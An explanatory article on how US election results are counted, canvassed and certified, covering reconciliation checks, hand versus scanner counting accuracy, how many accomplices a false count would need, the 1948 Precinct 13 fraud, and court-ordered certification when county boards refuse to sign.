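# Election Certification and Vote Counting as Checks That Rest on Local Officials

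## How an American election result is counted, checked and signed

Election certification is the formal act by which public officials declare an election's count complete and its totals official. In the United States it ends a process of several weeks. Poll workers tally ballots on election night, usually with scanners. County or town officials then check those tallies against the records of who voted and correct mistakes, in a review called the canvass. A local board or clerk signs the corrected totals, and state officials add up the local returns and sign the sum. No national body counts voters' ballots, even for president. The states run every election, under their own rules and some federal ones, and most leave the work to counties, cities and towns.

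Because of this dispersal, anyone who wanted to falsify a statewide result would need help from many people, each of whom could refuse. It also lets a few officials delay a correct result by declining to sign.

The best national figures come from the Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS), which the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) conducts after every federal general election. The EAC is a federal agency that advises election offices but does not regulate them. Its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) lists 6,461 local jurisdictions, 95,815 voting locations and 772,433 poll workers for the November 2024 election, or about eight workers per location. Officials counted more than 158 million ballots (EAC, 2025).

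The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) gives a larger count of more than 10,000 jurisdictions, from towns with a few hundred registered voters to one jurisdiction with over 5 million. The survey's 6,461 are the units for which states send in data, and a state may combine many towns that run their own polls into one county's figures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* cautions that some local data are incomplete or do not compare well between states, so the totals are close approximations.

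### From the ballot to the election-night total

In 2024, 37.4 percent of voters went to a polling place on Election Day. There, a poll worker finds the voter in the poll book (the list of people registered to vote there), confirms eligibility and hands over a ballot. The voter marks the ballot and, in most places, feeds it into a scanner that records the votes and keeps the paper. Poll workers are temporary staff whom local offices recruit and train, often from both major parties. Most of them in 2024 were over 61, and nearly half of jurisdictions reported serious trouble finding enough of them. That year, 86.4 percent of jurisdictions used scanners and 21 percent did some counting by hand. Over 98 percent had equipment that left a paper ballot or another paper record.

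The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass* describes what should happen when the polls close. The scanner prints its totals on a strip of paper called a poll tape, which the poll workers usually sign. They compare the number of ballots cast with the number of voters who checked in. If the elections office sent pre-printed ballots, they also confirm that the voted, spoiled (mismarked and exchanged) and unused ballots add up to the number delivered. Then they secure the ballots and the scanner's memory device and return them to the office. A log records each person who takes charge of a container, and this record is called the chain of custody.

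About 30 percent of voters cast their ballots by mail in 2024. Election office staff, rather than poll workers, check these voters' eligibility, using the ballot envelope. They look for a missing or mismatched signature, or for missing identifying details that the state requires. Many states let voters "cure" such a defect by supplying what is missing. Officials counted 98.8 percent of the mail ballots that voters returned in 2024, and 1.5 percent went through curing.

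The local office adds up the precinct and mail totals and publishes them on election night. The Massachusetts Secretary of State's *Where Do I Find Election Results?* describes a typical process in which poll workers announce the first figures soon after the polls close, news organizations pick them up, and the figures change as officials count more ballots. News organizations may project a winner from these figures, but a projection has no legal force. Even a results page that reads "100% Precincts Reporting" is unofficial, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026).

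### The canvass and the local signature

Election-night totals leave out some valid votes. Some states accept mail ballots that arrive after Election Day, including those from troops and citizens abroad. Staff must also research provisional ballots, which poll workers give to people whose eligibility they cannot confirm at the polls. During the canvass, the office adds the ballots that qualify and rechecks the election-night count. It compares the poll tapes with the published totals and the number of check-ins with the number of ballots, and checks the custody logs for gaps. The Commission's guide recommends doing this precinct by precinct, because a jurisdiction's grand totals can match even when some voters received the wrong ballot.

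Most states also require an audit, in which officials test whether the machines counted correctly. Some hold it before certification and some after.

Staff do most of this work, but hard cases go to a canvassing board, the body that conducts or reviews the canvass. It rules on doubtful signatures, unclear marks and provisional ballots. In many places it also certifies. The Election Reformers Network's *Key Election Oversight Bodies across the States* (2026), a brief from a group that studies how election offices work, shows how much the certifying body varies:

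| Who certifies locally | States |
|---|---|
| A local election board that also runs most of election administration | 16 |
| A canvassing board that exists mainly to canvass and certify | 12 |
| The county's governing body, such as its commissioners or supervisors | 12 |
| The local election official, such as a clerk | 10 |

Party politics affects nearly all of these posts. Local parties nominate most members of the 16 states' election boards, and in Mississippi voters elect them. Nine of those states give each board an odd number of seats, which guarantees one party a majority, while the other seven use an even number to keep the parties balanced. Brookings' *Counting the votes in 2024* (2024) explains that Michigan has separate four-member canvassing boards, with two members from each major party. In Arizona, the elected county supervisors certify results alongside their other county duties.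 According to Bolts' *Who Counts Our Elections?*, Alabama's canvassing boards consist of the probate judge, the circuit clerk and the sheriff, all of whom are also elected.

The person who signs, then, need not have counted anything. An Arizona supervisor relies on a canvass that other people carried out.

State law sets the calendar, which varies from state to state, as the boards do. For the election of November 3, 2026, Michigan's county boards must meet by 9 a.m. on November 5 and proceed without delay, according to *Michigan Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. North Carolina's county boards meet on November 13 to complete the canvass, and Arizona's county supervisors have until November 19, according to the group's *North Carolina* and *Arizona* guides (both 2026).

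### The state's signature, and the extra steps for president

Local certification settles a race for sheriff or county commissioner unless someone seeks a recount or goes to court. In other races, local officials send their certified returns to a designated state officer or board, which canvasses them again, adds them up and certifies the winner by a deadline set by state law. For congressional races, the state's certificate of election then goes to the House or the Senate, according to Protect Democracy's *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026).

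In Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania, the secretary of state alone certifies the statewide result (Pennsylvania calls this official the secretary of the commonwealth). In North Carolina the state board of elections certifies it, and in Michigan a board of state canvassers does. Wisconsin has a commission of three Republicans and three Democrats.

A presidential election adds three steps. Voters are choosing a slate of electors, so the governor signs a certificate of ascertainment, which names the electors who won. The electors meet in their own states in December and cast their votes. Congress counts those votes in a joint session on January 6, under rules it tightened in the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022. Any recount has to finish in time for the governor's certificate, so several states certify the presidential race on a separate schedule.

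### What a chief election official can decide alone

Each state has a chief election official, a person or board that heads its election administration. In *Unilateral Election Administration*, the law professor John J. Martin (2026) counts 40 states that give the post to one person, the secretary of state in 38 and the lieutenant governor in Alaska and Utah. Voters elect 33 of these officials, governors appoint four and legislatures choose three. The other ten states use an appointed board. The Election Reformers Network found that no state has a nonpartisan way of filling the post. In 2026, 25 secretaries are running for election, ten of them for higher office.

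Martin reviewed the election codes of eleven states to learn what such an official can do without anyone's agreement. The widest powers concern the conditions under which people vote. In Georgia the secretary of state picks the voting equipment for every county. In many other states the chief official approves a list from which counties choose, and can withdraw approval. Expert advice is seldom binding. Louisiana's secretary, for example, must hire three to five independent experts to examine a voting system, but no statute requires the secretary to follow their findings.

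Several chief officials can also issue instructions that local offices must follow. Ohio's chief official can suspend or remove members of local election boards. In 2020 Pennsylvania's secretary of the commonwealth sent counties directives on how to treat mail ballots with missing envelopes or incomplete details, although no statute seems to have expressly granted that power. Martin reads the power as implied in the office.

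Chief election officials have less power over the count itself. Some can prescribe counting methods, and in several states one person can order a recount whatever the margin. Minnesota's secretary of state sits on the five-member board that certifies statewide results and appoints two of the other members, but must choose them from the state's district judges. Local officials do the tallying and canvassing, and Martin does not treat certification as a discretionary power. His survey leans toward battleground states, and he deliberately chose provisions that grant discretion, so it shows what the office could do but is a poor guide to how often anyone uses these powers. It does show fairly well where the danger lies. A partisan chief official could make voting harder or slower in the months before an election, but would find it much more difficult to change a county's total afterward without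 the county's help.

### Refusing to falsify and refusing to certify

Election tampering is harder when it requires other people's help, as a minor rule in the Commission's canvassing guide illustrates. When voting equipment comes back from a polling place, staff inspect the seals, record where they stored it and close the log with two signatures, preferably from people of different parties. An employee who took a scanner away for an hour to tamper with it could not produce a clean log alone, because a colleague would have to sign a false entry. If the colleague refused, the log would have a gap that someone reviewing the canvass could ask about.

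This is a cooperation-dependent check, which works because a wrongdoer needs help from people who may refuse. The second signer needs no technical skill. The check fails if the two signers collude or the second signs without looking, and it disappears if one person or program fills both roles.

There is some evidence that checks of this kind work. Chicago had large ballot-box stuffing operations until the early 1980s, and Ohio State University's *Bipartisanship in Election Administration* attributes their end partly to reforms that made it easier to staff polling places with workers from both parties. The same page notes that the bipartisan staffing rule does little where one party has hardly any members or where officials do not take it seriously. In *Adversarial Election Administration*, Rebecca Green (2023) likens rival partisans in election offices to opposing sides in the justice system,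 but she also grants that the formula is imperfect.

An election official who refuses to falsify results, by declining a request to alter, invent or discard votes or totals, blocks an attempt to steal the election. But refusing to certify, which means declining to sign totals that the canvass has established, can itself be an attempt to steal it, because the votes in an unsigned total may never be added to the statewide count.

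Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 12,670 votes in the first certified count, and by 11,779 after a recount. He won Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, by more than 200,000. If the state had certified its results without Fulton's correct and complete returns, Donald Trump would have carried Georgia, even if nobody had tampered with a ballot.

Falsifying enough votes to change a statewide race would usually take accomplices in many offices, but withholding a county's totals takes fewer people. County boards in the battleground states mostly have three to five members, so two or three of them can do it, and where a single clerk certifies, one person can.

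An official who refuses to certify may sincerely claim that signing would mean making a false statement. The Commission describes certification as attesting to "a true and accurate accounting of all votes cast," and a supervisor who counted no votes might hesitate to sign that. *Election Certification*, Lauren Miller Karalunas's 2025 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, defines certification more narrowly, as confirming that the required steps after the election have taken place.

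The narrower reading of a board's role better fits how the work is divided. By the time a board meets to sign, other people have reconciled the ballots, and a candidate who still doubts the result can ask for a recount or contest the election in court, which requires evidence. County boards generally have no authority to investigate fraud. State courts have long treated certification as a ministerial duty, one an official has no legal discretion to decline, and a judge can enforce it with a writ of mandamus, an order to perform the duty.

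Because officials must sign the result, they cannot also be the last safeguard against a false count. That job falls to the people who count and reconcile the ballots before the signature, and to the auditors and judges who can reopen the result afterward.

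## Counting and canvassing in the county, and how many people a false count would need

After the polls close and before the board certifies the results, election workers repeatedly compare different records of the election. Different people and machines produce these records, so an error in one usually makes it disagree with the others. Each comparison reveals some discrepancies and misses others.

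| Comparison | What a mismatch can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots in the box against voters who checked in | An extra or missing ballot | Votes that the scanner misread |
| Voted, spoiled and unused ballots against the number delivered | Missing or surplus ballot paper | Problems at sites that print ballots as voters arrive |
| Seals and custody log against the containers that reach the office | An opened container, or a gap in who held it | Tampering by people who all signed the log together |
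| Mail ballots accepted against mail ballots counted | A batch that staff left out or counted twice | A wrong decision about a voter's signature |
| Provisional ballots against voter records | A person who was not eligible or had already voted | A mistake in the voter records |
| Poll tapes against published totals | Typing and upload errors, or a missing precinct | An error on the tape itself |
| A hand count of some paper ballots against the scanner's totals | A scanner that misread or misreported votes | Ballots that should not have been in the box |

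### Closing night

Poll workers compare the number of ballots with the number of check-ins while the poll book, the ballots and their colleagues are still in one room. A difference of one or two often has an ordinary explanation, such as a voter who checked in and left without voting. A surplus of ballots is harder to fix because ballots are secret, so nobody can identify the improper one. *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues) describes Wisconsin's remedy, a "drawdown" in which officials remove ballots at random until the numbers match. The draw may well remove a lawful vote and leave the unlawful one in.

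The poll tape then records the precinct's total on paper before anyone at the county office handles it. Poll workers who sign the tape attest that the machine produced this total at the end of the day, though they cannot attest that the scanner read every ballot correctly. If someone later changed the precinct's figure in the county computer, it would no longer match the signed tape. If the signers come from rival parties, at least one of them has a strong motive to point out the mismatch.

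Seals and custody logs protect the paper ballots. Every later check, including a full hand recount, depends on the container holding the same ballots that voters cast. A broken seal alone does not prove tampering, since seals break in ordinary handling, but officials who cannot account for it lose their best means of settling a dispute.

### What the canvass catches

More than 4.8 million people voted in Michigan's election of November 3, 2026, a state record for a midterm. Boards with members from both parties reviewed and certified the results in all 83 counties, as Rajkovic (2026) reports in *Record 4.8 million Michiganders Voted in Midterm Elections*. On November 23 the Board of State Canvassers, which has two Democrats and two Republicans, unanimously certified the statewide results, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certify midterm election results* (2026).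 Jonathan Brater, the state's elections director, told the board that clerks and county canvassers had compared the unofficial results with the printed tapes and added overseas ballots that voters had mailed in time.

Comparing tapes with published totals mostly catches typing mistakes. Michigan Public's *The Mids* (2026) quotes Brater's explanation from the 2024 canvass that the scanners had counted correctly and their tapes were right, but clerks sometimes misread or mistyped the figures late at night after a very long day. A change between the election-night total and the certified total therefore usually means that the canvass worked.

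In Michigan's primary of August 4, 2026, Canton Township's election-night totals left out 823 absentee ballots from ten precincts, according to CBS News' *Over 800 absentee ballots in Canton left off election night totals* (2026). The machines had counted the ballots, but workers had moved some batches to another scanner because of trouble with the rollers on the high-speed scanners, and the system would not accept two batches with the same name. The Wayne County Board of Canvassers found the omission during its review, before certification.

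An omission of this kind can reverse the apparent result of a statewide race. On the night of Wisconsin's supreme court election in April 2011, JoAnne Kloppenburg led the sitting justice, David Prosser, but a data entry error had left out the city of Brookfield. When the Waukesha County clerk found the mistake, Prosser gained about 7,500 votes, and he finished the canvass 7,316 ahead. Many people on the losing side found the episode suspicious, and Kloppenburg requested a recount partly because of it. The recount cut Prosser's lead by 312 votes. The city had its own returns, separate from the county's spreadsheet, so anyone could compare the two.

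Mail and provisional ballots need a different check, because officials must first decide whether to count them. For a mail ballot, they check whether the registered voter sent it. In Maricopa County, Arizona, about 83 percent of nearly 1.6 million ballots in November 2026 were early ballots, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County Board of Supervisors certifies 2026 election results* (2026). A new state law lets voters skip the signature check by showing identification when they hand in the ballot at a polling place. The county posted its final results within eight days, its fastest count since at least 2006, which its elections director attributed partly to the law and partly to extra counting shifts.

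Officials tend to count provisional ballots late, because they need the other records to be complete before they can tell whether someone has already voted elsewhere. Once staff separate either kind of ballot from its envelope, they can no longer trace it to a voter, so a wrong decision to accept it is practically permanent.

Few Michigan candidates seemed likely to dispute the 2026 results. A Michigan Public reporter emailed all 83 county clerks, and of those who answered, only the Roscommon County clerk expected a recount. The state had received no recount petitions by early afternoon on the day of certification, according to WKAR's *Michigan certifies November election results after record-breaking turnout* (2026).

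Patrick Colbeck, a former Republican state senator who has long promoted false claims about the 2020 election, asked the state board to order an audit of a sample of voting machines before it certified the results. A board member asked whether he had evidence that anything had affected votes. He replied that he could not have evidence without inspecting the machines. Mary Ellen Gurewitz, the board's vice chair, told him that "our certification is not just a rubber stamp" and that the board had confidence in its certified equipment.

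Colbeck had no evidence of a problem, but he was right that a canvass does not fully test the scanners. If a scanner misreads ballots, its tape will be wrong but will still match the county's total. Michigan therefore tests equipment before each election and hand-checks a random selection of paper ballots afterward. In the 2024 audit, the hand count of more than 120,000 ballots differed from the machine totals by fewer than a dozen votes per candidate. This is better evidence than an inspection of the machines would be, because it measures how they counted real ballots. The timing is open to criticism because Michigan audits after the state board has certified, and in 2026 the deadline for requesting a recount fell two days after certification. An audit that found a serious fault could come too late for a candidate to request a recount.

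### How accurately people and scanners count

Critics of voting machines sometimes propose that election workers count every ballot by hand on election night. This would involve many more people than using a scanner, so it would be harder to change the count secretly, but it would also produce more honest mistakes. Verified Voting (2023), a group that works on election technology, notes that supporters of hand counts often assume they are accurate, while studies find that machines are more accurate.

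The most useful measurements of counting errors come from recounts. Ansolabehere and colleagues compared the first count with the recount in Wisconsin's 2011 supreme court race and its 2016 presidential race. They treated the recount as correct because officials do it slowly, in front of observers and for only one contest. They then added up the size of the errors in each precinct, ignoring whether an error helped or hurt a candidate. The more common method compares only the final totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In a made-up example with about 3,000 votes, the errors add up to 35 votes, but the net change is 5.

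| Ballots first counted | By hand | By scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2011 | 0.276% | 0.152% |
| Wisconsin, 2016, counties that recounted entirely by hand | 0.243% | 0.122% |
| New Hampshire, 2000 to 2004 | 1.98% | 0.95% |

The New Hampshire figures come from an earlier study by Ansolabehere and Andrew Reeves. In each row the hand count has about twice the scanner's error rate. The difference in Wisconsin is small, a little over one vote in a thousand, and the pattern reverses in the counties that recounted at least partly by machine in 2016. There, places that had first counted by hand had an error rate of 0.060 percent, against 0.142 percent for those that had used scanners. The hand-count figure is based on only 41 reporting units, so this reversal may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the factor of two as fixed.

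Ansolabehere and colleagues think most differences between first counts and recounts come from clerical errors, such as miscopied figures, and have little to do with how people or machines read ballots. This fits what Brater said about Michigan. The researchers also found that officials had neglected write-in votes, which made up about 1 percent of Wisconsin's 2016 total but caused roughly half of the errors. Fifteen of the state's 72 counties reported no votes for unregistered write-in candidates in either the first count or the recount, which the researchers thought unlikely. Scanners are little help with these votes because a person has to read the name.

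Experiments at Rice University found similar limits to people's accuracy, with error rates of between half a percent and 2 percent, depending on how the counting teams divided the work. One of the researchers, Byrne, says in Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) that such rates could matter in contests as close as that year's Iowa caucuses. Voting Rights Lab, an advocacy group, cites a Rice study in which participants counted two races on 120 ballots and got the results right only 58 percent of the time. That could still reflect a low error rate, since somebody who makes one mistake in every 440 votes would count all 240 votes correctly about 58 percent of the time.

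Voting Rights Lab also cites a full hand count in Nye County, Nevada, in 2022, and puts its error rate as high as 25 percent. That is far above any rate in the recount studies, so it should not be taken as typical of hand counting.

People count more accurately when they have less to count. Verified Voting points out that an auditor who hand-counts one batch, such as the ballots from a single scanner, has far fewer votes to count than a poll worker on election night and can spend more time on each. Audits take advantage of this, including the risk-limiting audit, in which auditors hand-check randomly drawn ballots until the sample confirms the reported winner to a set statistical standard or they have counted every ballot.

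Accuracy also affects how easy fraud is to hide. If honest precinct totals often differ from the paper ballots by 2 percent, a total falsified by that much can pass for a tired worker's mistake. The same false total would prompt questions if totals usually matched to within a few votes. Replacing scanners with election-night hand counts would therefore make each alteration harder to notice, although a falsifier would have to recruit more people.

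### How many people a false count would need

In 2006 a task force at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tried to measure how hard it would be to steal a statewide election. Norden (2006), in *The Machinery of Democracy*, summarizes the work, which drew on computer scientists, security specialists and election officials. The task force examined three kinds of equipment:

- touchscreen machines that stored votes only electronically;
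- touchscreen machines that also printed a paper record for the voter to check;
- scanners that read paper ballots at the polling place.

It listed more than 120 threats to this equipment and rated each by the number of "informed participants" it would require. An informed participant is someone whose help the scheme needs and who knows enough to stop or expose it. A poll worker who unwittingly switches on a faulty machine does not count, because she does not know there is anything to refuse. The measure is a direct way to rate a check that depends on cooperation, because it counts the people who could refuse.

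To rate the threats, the task force combined the 2004 presidential results of ten battleground states into a fictional state called Pennasota, where one candidate for governor beat the other by 1,769,818 votes to 1,689,650. For each threat, the experts listed the steps, estimated the minimum number of people each step would need, and worked out how often the steps would have to be repeated to reverse the result. They asked election officials whether these numbers were realistic and changed some of the estimates. They then recalculated the number of people needed with safeguards in place. To check that Pennasota was not a special case, they repeated the analysis with the actual 2004 results from Florida, New Mexico and Pennsylvania, and their findings held.

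A thief would have to falsify the count in many precincts to change the result in Pennasota, where the winner's margin was 80,168 votes. Moving one vote from the winner to the loser changes the margin by two, so the thief would have to move about 40,000. Moving 5 percent of the votes in a precinct of 818, the average for a Wisconsin reporting unit in 2016, would shift about 41 votes. The thief would need nearly a thousand such precincts, almost a quarter of the state, and at least one accomplice in each. If two people from different parties had to sign each tape, the minimum number of accomplices would double.

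Software attacks avoid this repetition because one altered program can affect many machines. The task force rated them the least difficult way to change a close statewide election and judged all three kinds of equipment equally vulnerable. It found a voter-verified paper record to be of "questionable security value" unless officials routinely compared a sample of it with the electronic totals. With such audits, it estimated, an attacker would have to involve hundreds more informed participants. Touchscreens without paper could not be audited this way. The best substitute was to test some randomly chosen machines under realistic conditions on Election Day, which the task force considered an imperfect safeguard.

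Few states had followed this advice in 2006. Twenty-six required a voter-verified paper record, and only 12 of those required regular audits. The task force also recommended banning wireless components, but only New York and Minnesota then banned them on all voting machines.

All these numbers are expert estimates, because no one can observe how many people a successful secret fraud needed. They also leave out money and skill, and according to Norden's summary, a software attack would probably be technically and financially demanding. The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute numbers. A software attack needs far fewer accomplices than precinct-by-precinct fraud, but audits remove much of that difference.

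Paperless touchscreens, for which the task force could find no strong remedy, have almost disappeared since then. Nearly all jurisdictions now have paper records, and most states require some kind of audit. Software remains a risk because most jurisdictions still count ballots with scanners.

Mail voting has also moved many ballots from polling-place scanners to central offices, where a fault can affect more precincts. The trouble in Canton began with two scanners and affected ten precincts. Voters also lose a chance to correct their ballots, because a polling-place scanner can return one with too many candidates marked or a race skipped. Norden's summary cites older data from precincts where more than 30 percent of voters were African American. Central scanners there lost up to 4.1 percent of votes, compared with 0.9 percent for polling-place scanners.

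### A model of falsifying and obstructing

A small model shows why spreading the work among many people has opposite effects on the two kinds of wrongdoing. Suppose a false count requires k people to agree, and each agrees with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them agree is p^k. If p is 0.5, five people all agree only about 3 percent of the time. Even if officials are unusually pliable and p is 0.9, the chance is 12 percent for 20 people and about 3 in 100,000 for 100.

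The model leaves out a further deterrent, which is that anyone who refuses to take part could report the plan. Somebody who approaches five people with p at 0.5 should expect two or three refusals.

By contrast, having more boards makes at least one refusal to certify more likely. If each of n boards refuses with probability q, again independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The United States has roughly 3,000 counties. If each board had a 0.1 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 95 percent, and the average number of refusals would be about three. For Michigan's 83 county boards alone, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 8 percent.

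The values of p and q are invented, and nobody has measured them, but the direction of the result does not depend on them. A false count becomes less likely as more people must cooperate to produce it, but each added board that must sign can also hold up a true count.

The design of a board also affects how easily its members can block certification or falsify a count. If each of five members would refuse one time in 20, independently of the others, a majority of at least three would refuse only about 0.12 percent of the time. On a board of four where two refusals are enough to block certification, that would happen 1.4 percent of the time, about twelve times as often. An even split between the parties makes falsification harder, because at least one member of the rival party has to go along, but it also lets one party's members deadlock the board.

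The two formulas measure unequal harms. A refusal to certify happens at a public meeting, and a judge can order the board to sign. Karalunas counted more than 30 local officials who had refused since 2020, and courts or state officials compelled certification every time. A successful false count is made in secret and stands unless someone discovers it.

### When people do not decide independently

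Both formulas assume that people decide independently, which is often untrue. In the earlier example, five people each agree half the time. If the political climate sways all five, each might be 90 percent likely to agree in half of elections and only 10 percent likely in the other half. The average is still 50 percent, but the chance that all five agree rises from 3 percent to about 30 percent. For ten people, it rises from 0.1 percent to 17 percent. Extra people add much less protection under shared pressure than the simple formula suggests.

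Shared party membership is the obvious source of such pressure, and including members of both parties is the obvious remedy. However strongly people influence one another, a whole group cannot agree more often than its least willing member does. Five loyal members of one party might all agree to a false count half the time. If the scheme also needs a rival who would agree one time in 100, the chance that all six agree cannot exceed 1 percent. A second signature from the other party therefore protects the count better than several from members of the same party, but only if the signer is a genuine rival.

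Pressure also changes how refusals to certify are spread across elections. An average of three refusals per election could mean three in every election or 30 in one election out of ten. In the second case, most elections would have no refusals, so the chance of at least one in a given election is lower than the formula predicts. But courts would sometimes face 30 urgent cases at once, with the same deadlines, perhaps from boards that had coordinated. Isolated refusals are a nuisance that states know how to handle, but it is uncertain how well they would handle many at once.

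A shared supplier is a different problem because it reduces k itself. If one company or consultant prepares the software for many counties and tampers with it, honest poll workers and clerks in those counties have no opportunity to refuse, since they don't know anything is wrong. For this reason, the Brennan Center's task force recommended that jurisdictions keep programming and administration decentralized. Where they do not, people independent of the supplier need to compare the output with the paper records afterward.

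The model also assumes that the people who must cooperate are a random sample. A party boss who chooses the election officials can fill the posts with people likely to agree, and in a close race he may need very few of them.

### Precinct 13

The best-known American example comes from Alice, a town in Jim Wells County, Texas. In August 1948 Lyndon Johnson, the future president, ran against Coke Stevenson in the Democratic runoff for the U.S. Senate. Texas was then so heavily Democratic that the nomination practically decided the seat. Johnson was still behind six days after the vote. Then, according to History News Network's *Box 13, part 2* (2004), which follows Robert Caro's biography of Johnson, a protégé of the local political boss George Parr "discovered" about 200 more votes, and Johnson won by 87.

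Luis Salas, the election judge in charge of the precinct's polling place, later confessed in an Associated Press interview, printed in the Clovis News-Journal, that he had certified enough fictitious ballots to steal the election. The LBJ Presidential Library (2023), which released recordings of the interviews, describes him as an associate of Parr. Salas was speaking in the 1970s, decades after the event, and the physical evidence is gone. The Seattle Times' *9 Is Still A Mystery* (1998) reported that fifty years after the runoff nobody knew where the ballot box was.

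The precinct was under suspicion before his confession, and even before the runoff. The Texas Observer (1977) found that the FBI's records on the case opened with a memo of August 3, 1948, about Salas, Precinct 13 and the first round of voting in July. The case for fraud is strong, but a confession and a lost box cannot show exactly how many votes were false.

Almost none of the assumptions that make the p^k model reassuring held in Precinct 13. The people involved were loyal to the same man, so their decisions were not independent. The election was one party's primary, so there were no poll workers from a rival party to object. The margin was also so small that Parr's circle needed only one precinct. Pennasota's thief had to overcome a lead more than 900 times as large, so he needed accomplices across the state.

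Local custom also helped, because both sides in Texas races used to hold back the counts from a few friendly precincts until they knew how many votes they needed. A poll tape that workers print and sign when voting ends removes that opportunity for ballots cast at a polling place, because it records the total before the rest of the state has reported. Ballots that officials count over the following days do not automatically have this protection, but an election office can come close to it by announcing on election night how many ballots it still holds.

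Recount laws focus on close races, where a few corrupt officials could change the result. Arizona requires a recount when the margin is 0.5 percent or less. In November 2026, this included a state house race in Legislative District 27, where one Republican had beaten another by 0.29 percent. A recount that only rereads the ballots would count any false ones again. Wisconsin also requires counties to balance the ballots against the poll books before recounting, but this helps only if the suspected official did not have sole control of the poll book.

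## County certification: a legal duty that some boards have refused

State courts have held for more than a century that a county board must certify the results even if it suspects fraud like that in Precinct 13, and that its members should take their suspicions to a prosecutor or a judge. Since 2020, dozens of local officials have refused to certify, mostly without evidence that the totals in front of them were wrong.

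### Why courts took the choice away

For a few years after the Civil War, some Southern states let the people who added up the returns decide which ones to accept. In Louisiana, Florida and South Carolina, state canvassing boards, then called "returning boards", had this power. Republicans controlled all three boards in 1876, and the boards rejected returns from places where they found violence or fraud. The boards had a real wrong to correct, because armed white groups allied with the Democratic Party were keeping Black citizens, most of them Republicans, from voting.

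The same power let a board choose the winner. In the presidential election of 1876, Louisiana's board threw out about 15,000 votes, most of them for the Democrat, Samuel Tilden. That turned Tilden's lead into a win for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who became president by one electoral vote. Historians still disagree about who would have won a fair election. In Florida's race for governor, the state supreme court ruled that the board had exceeded its powers and ordered it to canvass the county returns again. The Democrat then took office.

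Later cases mostly concerned smaller offices, but judges still worried about giving canvassers discretion. In 1909 Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that local canvassers could not look beyond the vote totals and investigate an election. Karalunas quotes its reasoning that such a power "would afford temptation and great opportunity for the commission of fraud." The court also noted that canvassers generally had no legal training. Georgia's supreme court had similarly held in 1899 that canvassers who noticed a defect could only refer it to the proper tribunal.

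A state could make up for board members' lack of training by giving every board a lawyer. But members would still be tempted to favor their party, because nearly all of them owe their seats to a party or to voters in a partisan election.

State statutes generally say that officials "shall" certify, and courts read the word as a command. The duty becomes ministerial, leaving the board nothing to decide, only when the canvass is complete and the totals are final. Until then a board has decisions to make and mistakes to correct, and the Wayne County canvassers were doing their job when they found Canton's 823 missing ballots in August 2026.

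### How a court compels a signature

Someone with a stake in the matter can petition a state court for a writ of mandamus. The petitioner must show that they have a clear legal right to have the task done and that the official has no discretion to decline it. The old rulings matter because judges generally cannot use mandamus to dictate a discretionary decision. If certification were discretionary, a judge could order a county board to hold a vote but could not order it to vote yes.

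The petitioner is usually a state official, such as the secretary of state, who cannot complete the statewide totals without the county's. Candidates in the affected races can generally sue as well. It is less clear whether ordinary voters can, since few courts have considered the question. Arizona's supreme court has allowed citizens and voters to sue over mandatory election duties, and a New Mexico statute lets any voter petition for the writ.

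According to the Protect Democracy guide to Arizona, if officials defy a court order to certify, a judge can hold them in contempt or appoint somebody else to do it at their expense. A county supervisor who neglects a duty without just cause also faces a $500 civil penalty, and knowingly refusing to perform an election duty is a misdemeanor. Appointing a substitute is probably the most useful of these remedies, because it gets the county's votes into the state total even if the supervisors keep refusing.

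A court considering a writ decides only whether the board must certify the results. A candidate who thinks the totals are wrong can seek a recount where state law allows one, or file an election contest, a lawsuit in which a judge hears evidence and can overturn the result. Evidence of a crime goes to a prosecutor. Georgia law requires board members who find an unresolved problem to certify the results and report the problem to the district attorney.

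Each of these procedures keeps the county's votes in the total while somebody examines the disputed ones, but a refusal to certify holds back every vote in the county, including thousands that nobody has questioned.

### The case for letting boards refuse

David Brown, the Republican on the canvass board of Boulder County, Colorado, refused to certify the November 2026 election because, he said, he could not vouch for what he was not allowed to inspect. He said officials treat the chain of custody, signature checks, software and network monitoring as outside the board's work. "Certification implies confidence. Confidence implies verification," he said. He did not claim to have evidence of wrongdoing, according to Robinson (2026), in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*.

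According to Boulder County (2026), the board certifies that the number of votes counted is no greater than the number of ballots cast, and that the number of ballots cast is no greater than the number of eligible voters. A member can check both against the county's reconciliation report without opening a scanner. Brown would be right if his signature vouched for the whole election system, but the statement is much narrower than that.

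Brown is right that the public may take "certified" to mean more than this. But his refusal did not get anyone access to the software, and could not have, because only a change in the law or the state's rules could widen what the board may inspect. He can campaign for that change and still sign the reconciliation.

Commissioners in Iron County, Utah, faced a harder case in 2024, because they had good reason to think that the law was treating their voters unfairly. About 400 primary ballots went into the mail by the June 24 deadline. The county's mail travels more than 170 miles to a processing center in Las Vegas, which postmarked these ballots after midnight, so they were late under Utah law.

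The commissioners postponed certification while they looked for a way to include the ballots, but state officials told them there was none. The county attorney, Chad Dotson, advised them that they had to certify and that the state would probably sue if they refused. The commissioners voted two to one to certify. Paul Cozzens, who voted no, said that "what is legal isn't always right." Mike Bleak, who voted yes, pointed to the word "shall" in the statute.

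Cozzens was probably right about the injustice, and the late ballots may have mattered, since the district's Republican primary for Congress ended with a margin of fewer than 200 votes after a recount. But refusing to certify would not have gotten the 400 late ballots counted, and it would have put all the county's other ballots at risk. The losing candidate took the postmark dispute to Utah's supreme court, which ruled against him. The county added drop boxes before the general election so that voters would no longer have to depend on the mail.

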